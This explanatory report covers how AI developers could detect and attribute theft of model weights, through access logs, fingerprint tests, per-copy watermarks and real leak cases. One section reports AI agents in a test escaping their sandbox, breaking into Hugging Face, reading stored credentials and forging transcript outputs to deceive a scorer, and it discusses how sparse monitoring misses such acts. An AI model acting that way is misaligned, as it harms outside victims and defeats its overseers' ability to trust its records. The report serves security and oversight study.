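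There is little public evidence that AI developers use such a system for the whole life of a model. Brown and colleagues note that some Nvidia chips can restrict which software runs on them, but that not all inference servers have these features. In May 2024, OpenAI called for chips that would let weights stay encrypted until a server loads them. Anthropic's archive lists a feasibility study of this kind of protection among the candidate research projects of February 2026, but the company chose two other projects.

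### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. Under the rules it introduced in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This approval process is the most useful of its published measures for an investigator because it produces a short list of who had access, why and when. Anthropic also said that it logs security events centrally and uses automatic alerts, and it required cloud companies that host its models to keep their own audit logs.

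Anthropic's most distinctive measure is a limit on outgoing data. When it announced the new rules, it explained that such limits make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. It called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. Introducing them had already helped, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems. Its report doesn't give the limit or say how long Anthropic keeps access records, so outsiders can't work out which of the two transfers described above the company would catch.

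The risk report of February 2026 lists ten controls. Besides the limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, they include a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, hourly logins for powerful accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. All of these could help an investigator, because each blocked attempt can leave a record. According to ai.rud.is, the August report again lists ten controls but blacks out the caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but this means readers can't see the exceptions to the controls.

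Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believes no other leading developer can stop such attackers either. These attackers are also the most likely to be able to alter the logs or avoid appearing in them.

Anthropic's records are incomplete. As of 19 October 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, still had "comprehensive, centralized records" of all critical AI development as a target for January 2027. The August report also describes an unlogged AI agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster of machines. Anthropic couldn't confirm its explanation because there was no monitoring record.

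Anthropic has built a working prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, and it now signs all the text that its models send within its own systems. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault. The main aim was to detect tampering with a model, but the same kind of check could expose weights hidden in answers. Warr, a co-author of the e-process paper, works at Anthropic. The company also plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

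OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less that would help an outsider judge their records. In 2023, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that it offered its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights remained controlled. That prevents customers from downloading the weights, but it doesn't stop an intruder inside the company from copying them. In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to the storage of its research weights needed several people's approval and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends security levels based on RAND's for models with certain dangerous capabilities. These levels describe how hard the weights should be to steal, but not how well the company could investigate a theft.

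### What outsiders have checked

Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's 2025 security controls and made what the company called "important suggestions" for improving them. Anthropic also holds several general security certificates, some of which required audits, and hires specialists to simulate attacks. These checks have some value, but a general certificate doesn't establish that the storage log records every read of a particular model.

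Another outside organisation, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of the February risk report about automating AI research, not the appendix on weight security. A member of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and, according to ai.rud.is, found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. That system looks for harmful behaviour by models and could catch an agent that tried to copy weights, but it only samples much of the traffic, at rates as low as 0.02%.

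None of these reviews, as described, tested whether investigators could later reconstruct an act of copying. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by having one team copy a harmless file as large as its model weights, by any route the team chose. Some months later, a second team would try to establish from the surviving logs who had read the file, when, and how much of it had left the network.

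## Recognising a stolen model outside the company

If a developer's logs don't show a theft, the first sign of it may be a suspiciously similar model offered by someone else. To find out whether that model derives from its own, the developer needs a model fingerprint, a measurable property that a model passes on to its derivatives. If the suspect model's weights are public, or a court orders their disclosure, the developer can compare them directly with its own. If the model is only available as an online service, the developer has to look for the fingerprint in its answers.

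### Comparing the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights from random starting values, but the finished weights still depend on those values. Two models with different starting values therefore end up with different weights, even if they learned from the same data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models are independent, meaning that their starting values were unrelated.

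Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing elements called hidden units. Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 14,336 per layer. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, each unit should pair with the unit in the same position, even after further training. If the models are independent, the pairs come out in random order. Five units would all line up by chance once in 120 tries, and ten units once in 3,628,800.

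The test measures how closely the pairs follow the expected order and combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability that two independent models would look at least this similar.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models built like Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The p-value was negligible for all 69 pairs of related models. One model in these pairs, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), over a third of the number used to train the original. The test also linked a leaked Mistral model to Llama 2. For four models unrelated to Llama 2, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

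This version assumes that both models list their units in the same order. A second version allows for reordered units and layers of different sizes. In most of the models tested, each unit computes two intermediate values, so the test pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, once by each value, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The test still recognised a model after the researchers had retrained any one of its 32 layers from scratch. It also showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in a smaller model.

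The second version has no mathematical guarantee against false matches. Its results on 141 pairs of independent models looked like proper p-values, but that is too few pairs to establish a very low error rate. Even with no false matches among them, the true rate could be about 2%. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different starting weights and compared them at four points in training. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among four but would have been a false match at a 5% threshold.

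Neither version can show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. If the developer and the suspect company both started from the same open-weight model, a match is no evidence of theft. A developer that trained its model from scratch and never released it has a much stronger case, because a related model could only have come from its own files. The developer would still have to rule out copies it had given to partners as the source.

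Later tests compare how models process the same inputs. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses 60 prompts to compare patterns of attention, which is how a model relates the words in a text to each other. Its experiments cover models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including some that had been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), pruned or merged with other models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that derived models stay close to the "trajectories" of their source models, while other model families follow different ones. It also notes that such methods commonly treat high similarity as evidence of a shared origin. Whether that is justified depends on how similar unrelated models can be.

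### Similar answers from unrelated models

Unrelated models can be very similar. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 factual prompts, compared the words each model was most likely to produce, and scored complete overlap as 1.

| Relationship between the models | Average score | Corrected for differences in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
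| Fine-tuned from the same base model | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Other models from the same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

By this measure, separately trained models looked more alike than models that shared weights. The test did better with copies stored at lower numerical precision, which scored between 0.82 and 0.92 against their originals, but the margin was still small because the highest score between two different models was 0.81.

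Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier test that counts matching words in two models' answers. Two models from the Pythia research family, trained separately on similar data, scored 0.80 against each other, while a model fine-tuned from one of them scored 0.77 against its source. The test gave the separately trained pair a p-value of about 0.00001, so anyone relying on it would have been very confident in a false accusation. Such mistakes could easily happen in a real dispute, because large developers all train on much of the same web text.

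Choosing the closest of several candidates can pick the wrong source, because one of them will always be closest, even if the real source isn't on the list. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on this approach or on thresholds found by trial, and proposes a method with statistical guarantees. Two other papers report better results than earlier tests. The test in *Stemma* (2026) needs only a model's answers. The one in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) looks at how models refuse requests, and it identified the sources of 76 derived models with high accuracy. To support an accusation of theft, such tests would also have to distinguish a stolen model from one trained separately on the same data.

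### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data, which separately trained models don't share. Developers normally shuffle the data randomly, and a model remembers what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early. If a suspect model also predicts the later examples better, it must derive at least partly from that training run, because an independently trained model can't reflect a random order it never followed.

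To run the test, the developer takes a random sample of its training texts and gets the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. The developer then calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the test works better if the developer first adjusts for this using the probabilities from a model known to be independent.

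The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. If the model is independent, ρ√*n* for *n* texts is approximately a draw from the standard normal distribution. When ρ is 0.01, 10,000 texts give a ρ√*n* of 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is too weak to count as evidence. A million texts give a ρ√*n* of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of them. The four exceptions were all among the smallest models tested, and three of the four had become much worse than their originals at predicting text. Twelve models derived from OLMo, another family of open research models, all had p-values below 10⁻⁴. Six models with different training runs all had p-values above 0.1. One widely used Pythia model matched the training order of a different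 dataset from the one in its documentation, which looks like a labelling error.

The traces can survive a lot of further training. One OLMo model still matched the order of its first pass through the data, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, after 544 billion more tokens. Another still matched, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, after 2.3 trillion more tokens, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

The number of queries is the main practical difficulty. Kuditipudi and colleagues give two figures for Pythia, 100,000 tokens in the main text of their paper and 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens (6.4 million tokens) in the appendix. They estimate that a test on 8 million short texts would cost $179.20 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. That is cheap, but their method needs seven requests per text, or 56 million in total. At 100 requests a second, the test would run for six and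 a half days, and the service's operator might well notice. The test also works if the service returns text without probabilities. With a single answer to each of 3 million prompts, the p-value for an OLMo model was 0.00016.

The developer also needs a record of the order of its training data, made before any dispute. To convince outsiders, it would have to show them some of that data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

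If the developer can't query the suspect model at all, it may still have text that the suspect wrote. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with earlier and later training data. The typical p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million, the length of about ten novels. Another version retrains the last part of the developer's model on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. For an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied widely. In small-scale experiments, this version stopped working when the suspect was trained further on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

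### Planted responses

A developer can also train its model to give particular answers to secret prompts. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably derives from the developer's model. Checking for these answers takes far fewer queries than testing for the training order, but only works if the developer trained the model to give them before the theft.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality. Each secret answer is plausible but unusual, chosen at random from *k* possible words. A model without the marks therefore has at most a 1 in *k* chance of giving it. If the developer tries *M* prompts and claims the model when more than *m* answers match, the probability of a false match is at most

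exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

Nasery and colleagues used *k* = 3. With ten prompts and a threshold of six matches, the formula gives an upper limit of 24% on the false-match rate. With 100 prompts and a threshold of 60, the limit is about one in 1.5 million. Having many pairs also helps because the developer may have to reveal a pair to prove its claim, and others could then filter that pair out.

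How well planted responses survive depends on the method. In *DNF* (2026), two further rounds of fine-tuning reduced one earlier scheme's success rate to 0% and left another's at 100%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning and that the marks also survived storage at lower precision.

Results for the same scheme can also conflict. *DNF* describes the scheme that stayed at 100% as fairly robust to merging the marked model with another. But in *KinGuard* (2026), a version of what appears to be the same scheme quickly lost its marks in merging, while *KinGuard*'s own marks stayed close to 100%. A developer would have to test its chosen marks on its own model, and a suspect model could still be stolen even if it didn't give the expected response.

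### Ten false matches in a thousand

How strong the evidence from a p-value below 1% is depends largely on how many models the developer has tested. If the developer screens 1,000 unrelated models at a 1% threshold, it should expect ten false matches, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If there is also one stolen copy and the test always detects it, the developer will have about 11 matches, only one of which is real.

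| Threshold | Expected false matches among 1,000 unrelated models | Share of matches that are real, with one stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 99.999% |

The developer can solve this with a much stricter threshold if its test gives exact p-values, as the training-order test and the first weight comparison do. Many of the results above would pass the strictest threshold in the table. A similarity score calibrated on a few dozen models can't support such a threshold, because nobody has measured how often a one-in-a-million coincidence occurs. The developer could still use such a score to choose which models to examine more closely.

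An extremely small p-value rules out chance as the explanation for a match, but the match could still come from a common ancestor, an authorised copy or a mislabelled file.

### Naming the leaker

Even a conclusive match proves only that a model came from a particular developer. If the developer has given its weights to 50 customers and a copy appears online, a fingerprint that all 50 copies share can't show which customer's copy it was. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership and identifying the recipient as separate capabilities, and notes that identifying the recipient requires an identifier for each copy.

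A per-copy mark is a hidden difference placed in each distributed copy. Each bit of the mark doubles the number of copies that the developer can tell apart, so ten bits are enough for 1,024 recipients:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to mark models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The developer trains a set of small add-ons once and merges a different combination into each customer's copy. Secret prompts steer the model towards particular experts, and which experts it uses reveals the customer's code. A code with eight positions and six options for each would distinguish 6⁸ = 1,679,616 customers.

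In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases when they had access to the weights, and in at least 98.8% when they had only the outputs. At 98.8%, 12 attributions in 1,000 would fail. Failing to identify anyone does little harm, but identifying an innocent customer could lead to a wrongful lawsuit.

Ten bits are not enough if several recipients combine their copies, because the result may mix their marks. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos devised a code for this situation that assigns the bits at random, with a different probability of a 1 at each position. Where the recipients' copies agree, the combined copy normally agrees with them, so over a long code it resembles each of their copies more than it resembles an innocent recipient's.

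*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the original length of this code. For *n* recipients, up to *c* of whom combine their copies, and an accepted probability ε of a false accusation, it is

100*c*² ln(*n*/ε)

With 1,000 recipients and a one-in-1,000 chance of a false accusation, the logarithm is about 13.8. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues calculated that a code about a fifth as long would typically be enough.

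| Recipients who combine copies | Original length in bits | About five times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,526 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 34,539 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 138,155 | 27,600 |

According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), Tardos proved that a code's length must grow at least as fast as the square of *c*. The length of an earlier code by Boneh and Shaw grew with the fourth power.

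A model may not have room for such long codes. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing marks for image generators may hold too few bits. Language models may have more room. If each planted response counted as one bit, present or absent, the 24,576 pairs Nasery and colleagues planted would be enough for the shorter code against five recipients, but not ten.

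A per-copy mark shows which copy was stolen, but not who stole it. If an intruder stole the weights from a cloud company, the mark would point to that company, whose only fault might be failing to notice the theft. If an intruder took the unmarked original from the developer's own storage, the stolen weights would carry no mark.

### Models trained on another model's answers

A company can imitate another developer's model without having its weights by training its own model on many of the original's answers, which is called distillation. This may violate the developer's terms of service, but it requires only an ordinary customer account, not a break-in. A developer that mistook a distilled model for a stolen one would search its storage logs for a theft that hadn't happened.

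Fingerprint tests differ in whether they are meant to match a distilled model to the original. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights, so their test should find no match. *AttnDiff* includes distilled models among the derivatives that a good test should recognise, so a match on its test could mean either that the weights were copied or that the model was distilled.

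The training-order test could be ambiguous too. Its text-only version works because a model's answers contain faint traces of its training order, and a model trained on enough of those answers might pick up the same traces. Planted responses should be less ambiguous, since a distilled model would normally learn them only if the answers it was trained on included replies to the secret prompts.

The best way to tell a stolen model from a distilled one is to compare the suspect model's weights with the original's. If the developer can't get the suspect model's weights, its own request log may help. Millions of systematic requests from a few accounts would suggest distillation, though the company behind them could also have stolen the weights.

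### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei released the weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to TMTPost (2025), the account's owner, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters. The owner also pointed out that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

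Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that it had developed Pangu Pro MoE from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued the training of anyone else's model. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said that some basic components drew on open-source code, in line with the usual rules. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* also covered the dispute and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

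Huawei's explanation fits the copyright line, which shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code but not whether it used the weights. The correlation is more serious, but it measures how similarly the parameters are distributed, not whether individual units match. Models with similar designs and training methods might have similar distributions without sharing any weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the paper behind the claim, compared Qwen2.5-14B with another Qwen model as a baseline and found large differences. One comparison can't establish how often a correlation of 0.927 would occur by chance.

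The paper also argues that its fingerprint is robust because it survived Pangu's training on 13 trillion tokens. That reasoning is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. The paper acknowledges that the two models split text into tokens differently. This makes a simple copy less likely, although a company can replace a model's tokenizer.

Both sets of weights were public, so anyone could have compared them unit by unit. A very small p-value from such a test would have been much better evidence than the correlation. Finding no match would have been harder to interpret, because 13 trillion tokens is about 17 times as much further training as Llemma had. The similarity justified a closer look, but the published evidence didn't prove that Huawei had copied the model.

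### A copy run in private

All these tests need the suspect model's weights, its answers or at least some text it generated. Many browsers that received the rogue Google certificate sent DigiNotar an OCSP request, but a copied model can run without contacting its developer.

A state agency could run stolen weights on its own computers for years, for instance to search software for flaws or sort through intercepted messages, without publishing any of the output. Unless someone leaked the copy, the developer would have nothing to test for any marks it had planted.

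## What AI companies have established after real incidents

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the copies appeared in public, so the developers only had to find out who had passed them on.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Because Meta had distributed the files itself, its logs could at best have given it a list of approved recipients. If every recipient got identical files, Meta could not have used the leaked copy to narrow that list. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it has not publicly named the source of the leak.

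In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model.

Mensch's statement suggests that Mistral knew which customer the copy had come from. Mistral could have learned this from a per-copy mark or by phoning its customers, since only a few had received the model. It didn't publish how the watermark worked or whether it had helped. The model's origin is better established, because Mensch said that Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2, and the weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues independently found the same link.

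Neither leak required a break-in. As of late October 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of one of its most capable models. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a developer might not notice one or might not announce it.

### The Google engineer who copied 1,000 files

The best-documented theft from an AI company didn't involve model weights, as far as is publicly known. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential documents about the chips, networks and software it uses to train and run large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He first pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection.

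NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* reports that Google became alarmed only in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files. Google then searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first more than 18 months old. Unlike Microsoft after the theft of its signing key, Google still had the logs it needed, but they hadn't led anyone to stop Ding while he was copying.

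The US Department of Justice cited more than 500 stolen files when it first charged Ding in March 2024, and more than 1,000 when it expanded the charges a year later. An early count may therefore be too low even when the thief is known and the logs survive.

While Ding was in China, someone at Google scanned his badge so that he would appear to be at work. NTD reports that Google's own investigators discovered this. The case shows that an insider with a helper can falsify door logs.

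A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's finding that the evidence was insufficient to prove that Ding "knew or intended" between May 2022 and April 2023 that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Google's logs could show what Ding had copied and when, but not whom he had copied it for.

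On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, for the trade-secret thefts. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

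On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him, including Zhisuan, which he founded while working for Google. The department said Zhisuan had "engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets. That wording leaves open whether anyone has built a working system from Google's designs.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In 2026 AI companies also had to investigate break-ins by their own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. The largest known case began with a security test at OpenAI called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal package store. They used flaws in that store to reach the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports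 that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 also lists several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continue to do both |
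| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a scan of the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package store fails, responders find that someone had taken it over with administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilds the store and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
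| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual activity linked to the package store | OpenAI begins to stop the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies connect their investigations |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim announced it. It already had enough records to show that agents were misbehaving. But in early July, its incident response managers either didn't know about the message board or didn't realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings. DigiNotar made a similar mistake in 2011, when it treated each discovery of rogue certificates as the last.

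Comparing the two companies' evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence because each company had collected its evidence separately, and the agents would have had to fake both sets to create a false match.

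OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But it is easier to design monitoring for an incident whose details are already known, so the claim doesn't establish how well the monitoring would detect a future incident.

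### What OpenAI gave the outside investigators

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and depended on OpenAI for their evidence.

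| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | From the first file an agent wrote to the store, on 20 April, to the response in July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Message board | The servers themselves, including the storage preserved on 5 July | A copy of 1.2 million entries from one part of the store |
| Transcripts | Millions of runs from training and testing | About 1,300 |
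| Times of individual actions | To the minute for the main events | Mostly reconstructed, with exact times for 20 actions as a check |
| Evidence from outside OpenAI | Hugging Face's findings and a review by the security firm CrowdStrike | Mainly published accounts |

OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded assessing how far the agents had got into any company's systems, whether OpenAI's investigation was adequate, and whether its technical report was accurate. The researchers didn't see that report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' own report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

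The researchers did not simply accept the transcripts as complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. If 3% of all messages had no matching transcript, the chance that 100 random messages would include none of them is

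0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so even a perfect result would have left a gap of up to about 3% possible. Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, and the researchers put the share of board activity they could see at a little over 90%.

Fox-IT could make no such estimate at DigiNotar, because it had no independent list of signatures from which to draw a sample.

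### Genuine logs of false events

An agent's transcript contains its reasoning, the commands it gives and the computer's replies. Some agents wanted to cheat on the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to run a different command from the one in the transcript and get back a false reply. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out better forgeries they had missed.

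OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That can be true despite the 96 transcripts, which seem to contradict it. The agents made the computer give a false reply, which the log recorded correctly, and they apparently didn't edit the logs afterwards. A tamper-evident log would not detect this, because every entry would be exactly as the software had written it.

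OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package store, so someone could have altered the board before it was copied. Fox-IT would have recognised this weakness. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and the agents had little reason to delete them. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board in a way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

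The researchers also couldn't read all the evidence themselves, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no instance of it.

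They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents either, because OpenAI had shut it down. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In this case, METR got nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers.

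The two investigations also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The second account is better supported, because it draws on the agents' own messages and explains why they kept going after working out how to produce the answers. The investigators disagreed about motive even though they could read the agents' reasoning, so they would probably find a human thief's motive harder to establish.

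### Breaches that took longer to surface

OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only after a delay. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the incidents began in April, so the public learned of the first one at least three months after it happened.

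Both companies were investigating systems they had started themselves, running under their own accounts. A developer looking for an intruder wouldn't know in advance which accounts or machines to examine.

### More evidence than a thief would leave

The agents' break-ins are a good test of whether a company can reconstruct events from its records, but for several reasons they are weak evidence about whether it would notice someone copying its weights.

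OpenAI had a written record of the agents' commands and much of their reasoning because the agents were its own software. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents that falsified their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. A thief who wanted to keep stolen weights secret would try to deceive the investigators and wouldn't leave them a written plan.

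Hugging Face noticed the attack, cut off the agents' access and kept records that OpenAI could compare with its own. If someone copied weights from a developer's servers, there might be no second victim with such records.

The amount of data differs too. One of the larger files that OpenAI says the agents copied was 731 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model would be more than 1,300 times that size. The incident therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed a much larger transfer. Since then, OpenAI has been adding alarms for unusually large transfers out of its research systems.

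On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI later moved the weights of the research models to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Its report doesn't say whether the agents could have reached any weights, or whether anyone checked the storage logs for unexplained reads. OpenAI may have restricted access to the weights only to keep its staff from running a dangerous model. But after an intrusion like this, a developer should be able to say whether anyone read its weights and give the evidence for its answer.

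### When a developer has to report a theft

Three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents, and under each the deadline depends on what the developer has found out.

| Rules | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | When unauthorised access to the weights or their removal "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
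| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | When the theft is "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | 72 hours after learning of the incident, or of facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it happened |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | When it is a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes the "exfiltration" of weights | Five days after learning that the model was involved |

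New York amended its act before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law follows California's much more closely but keeps the 72-hour deadline. The EU code is voluntary, though the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

If a developer found that 300 gigabytes had left one of its inference servers for an unknown address, but couldn't tell whether the data were model weights, California's law would not require it to report this as a critical safety incident. Even with proof that the data were a full copy of the weights, the developer would have to report it only if someone had died or been hurt. The original New York text would have required a report if the facts supported a reasonable belief in a theft and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

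The EU code has the strictest rule on suspected incidents. Signatories must report a serious breach even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, neither of which Microsoft could have supplied for the theft of its signing key.

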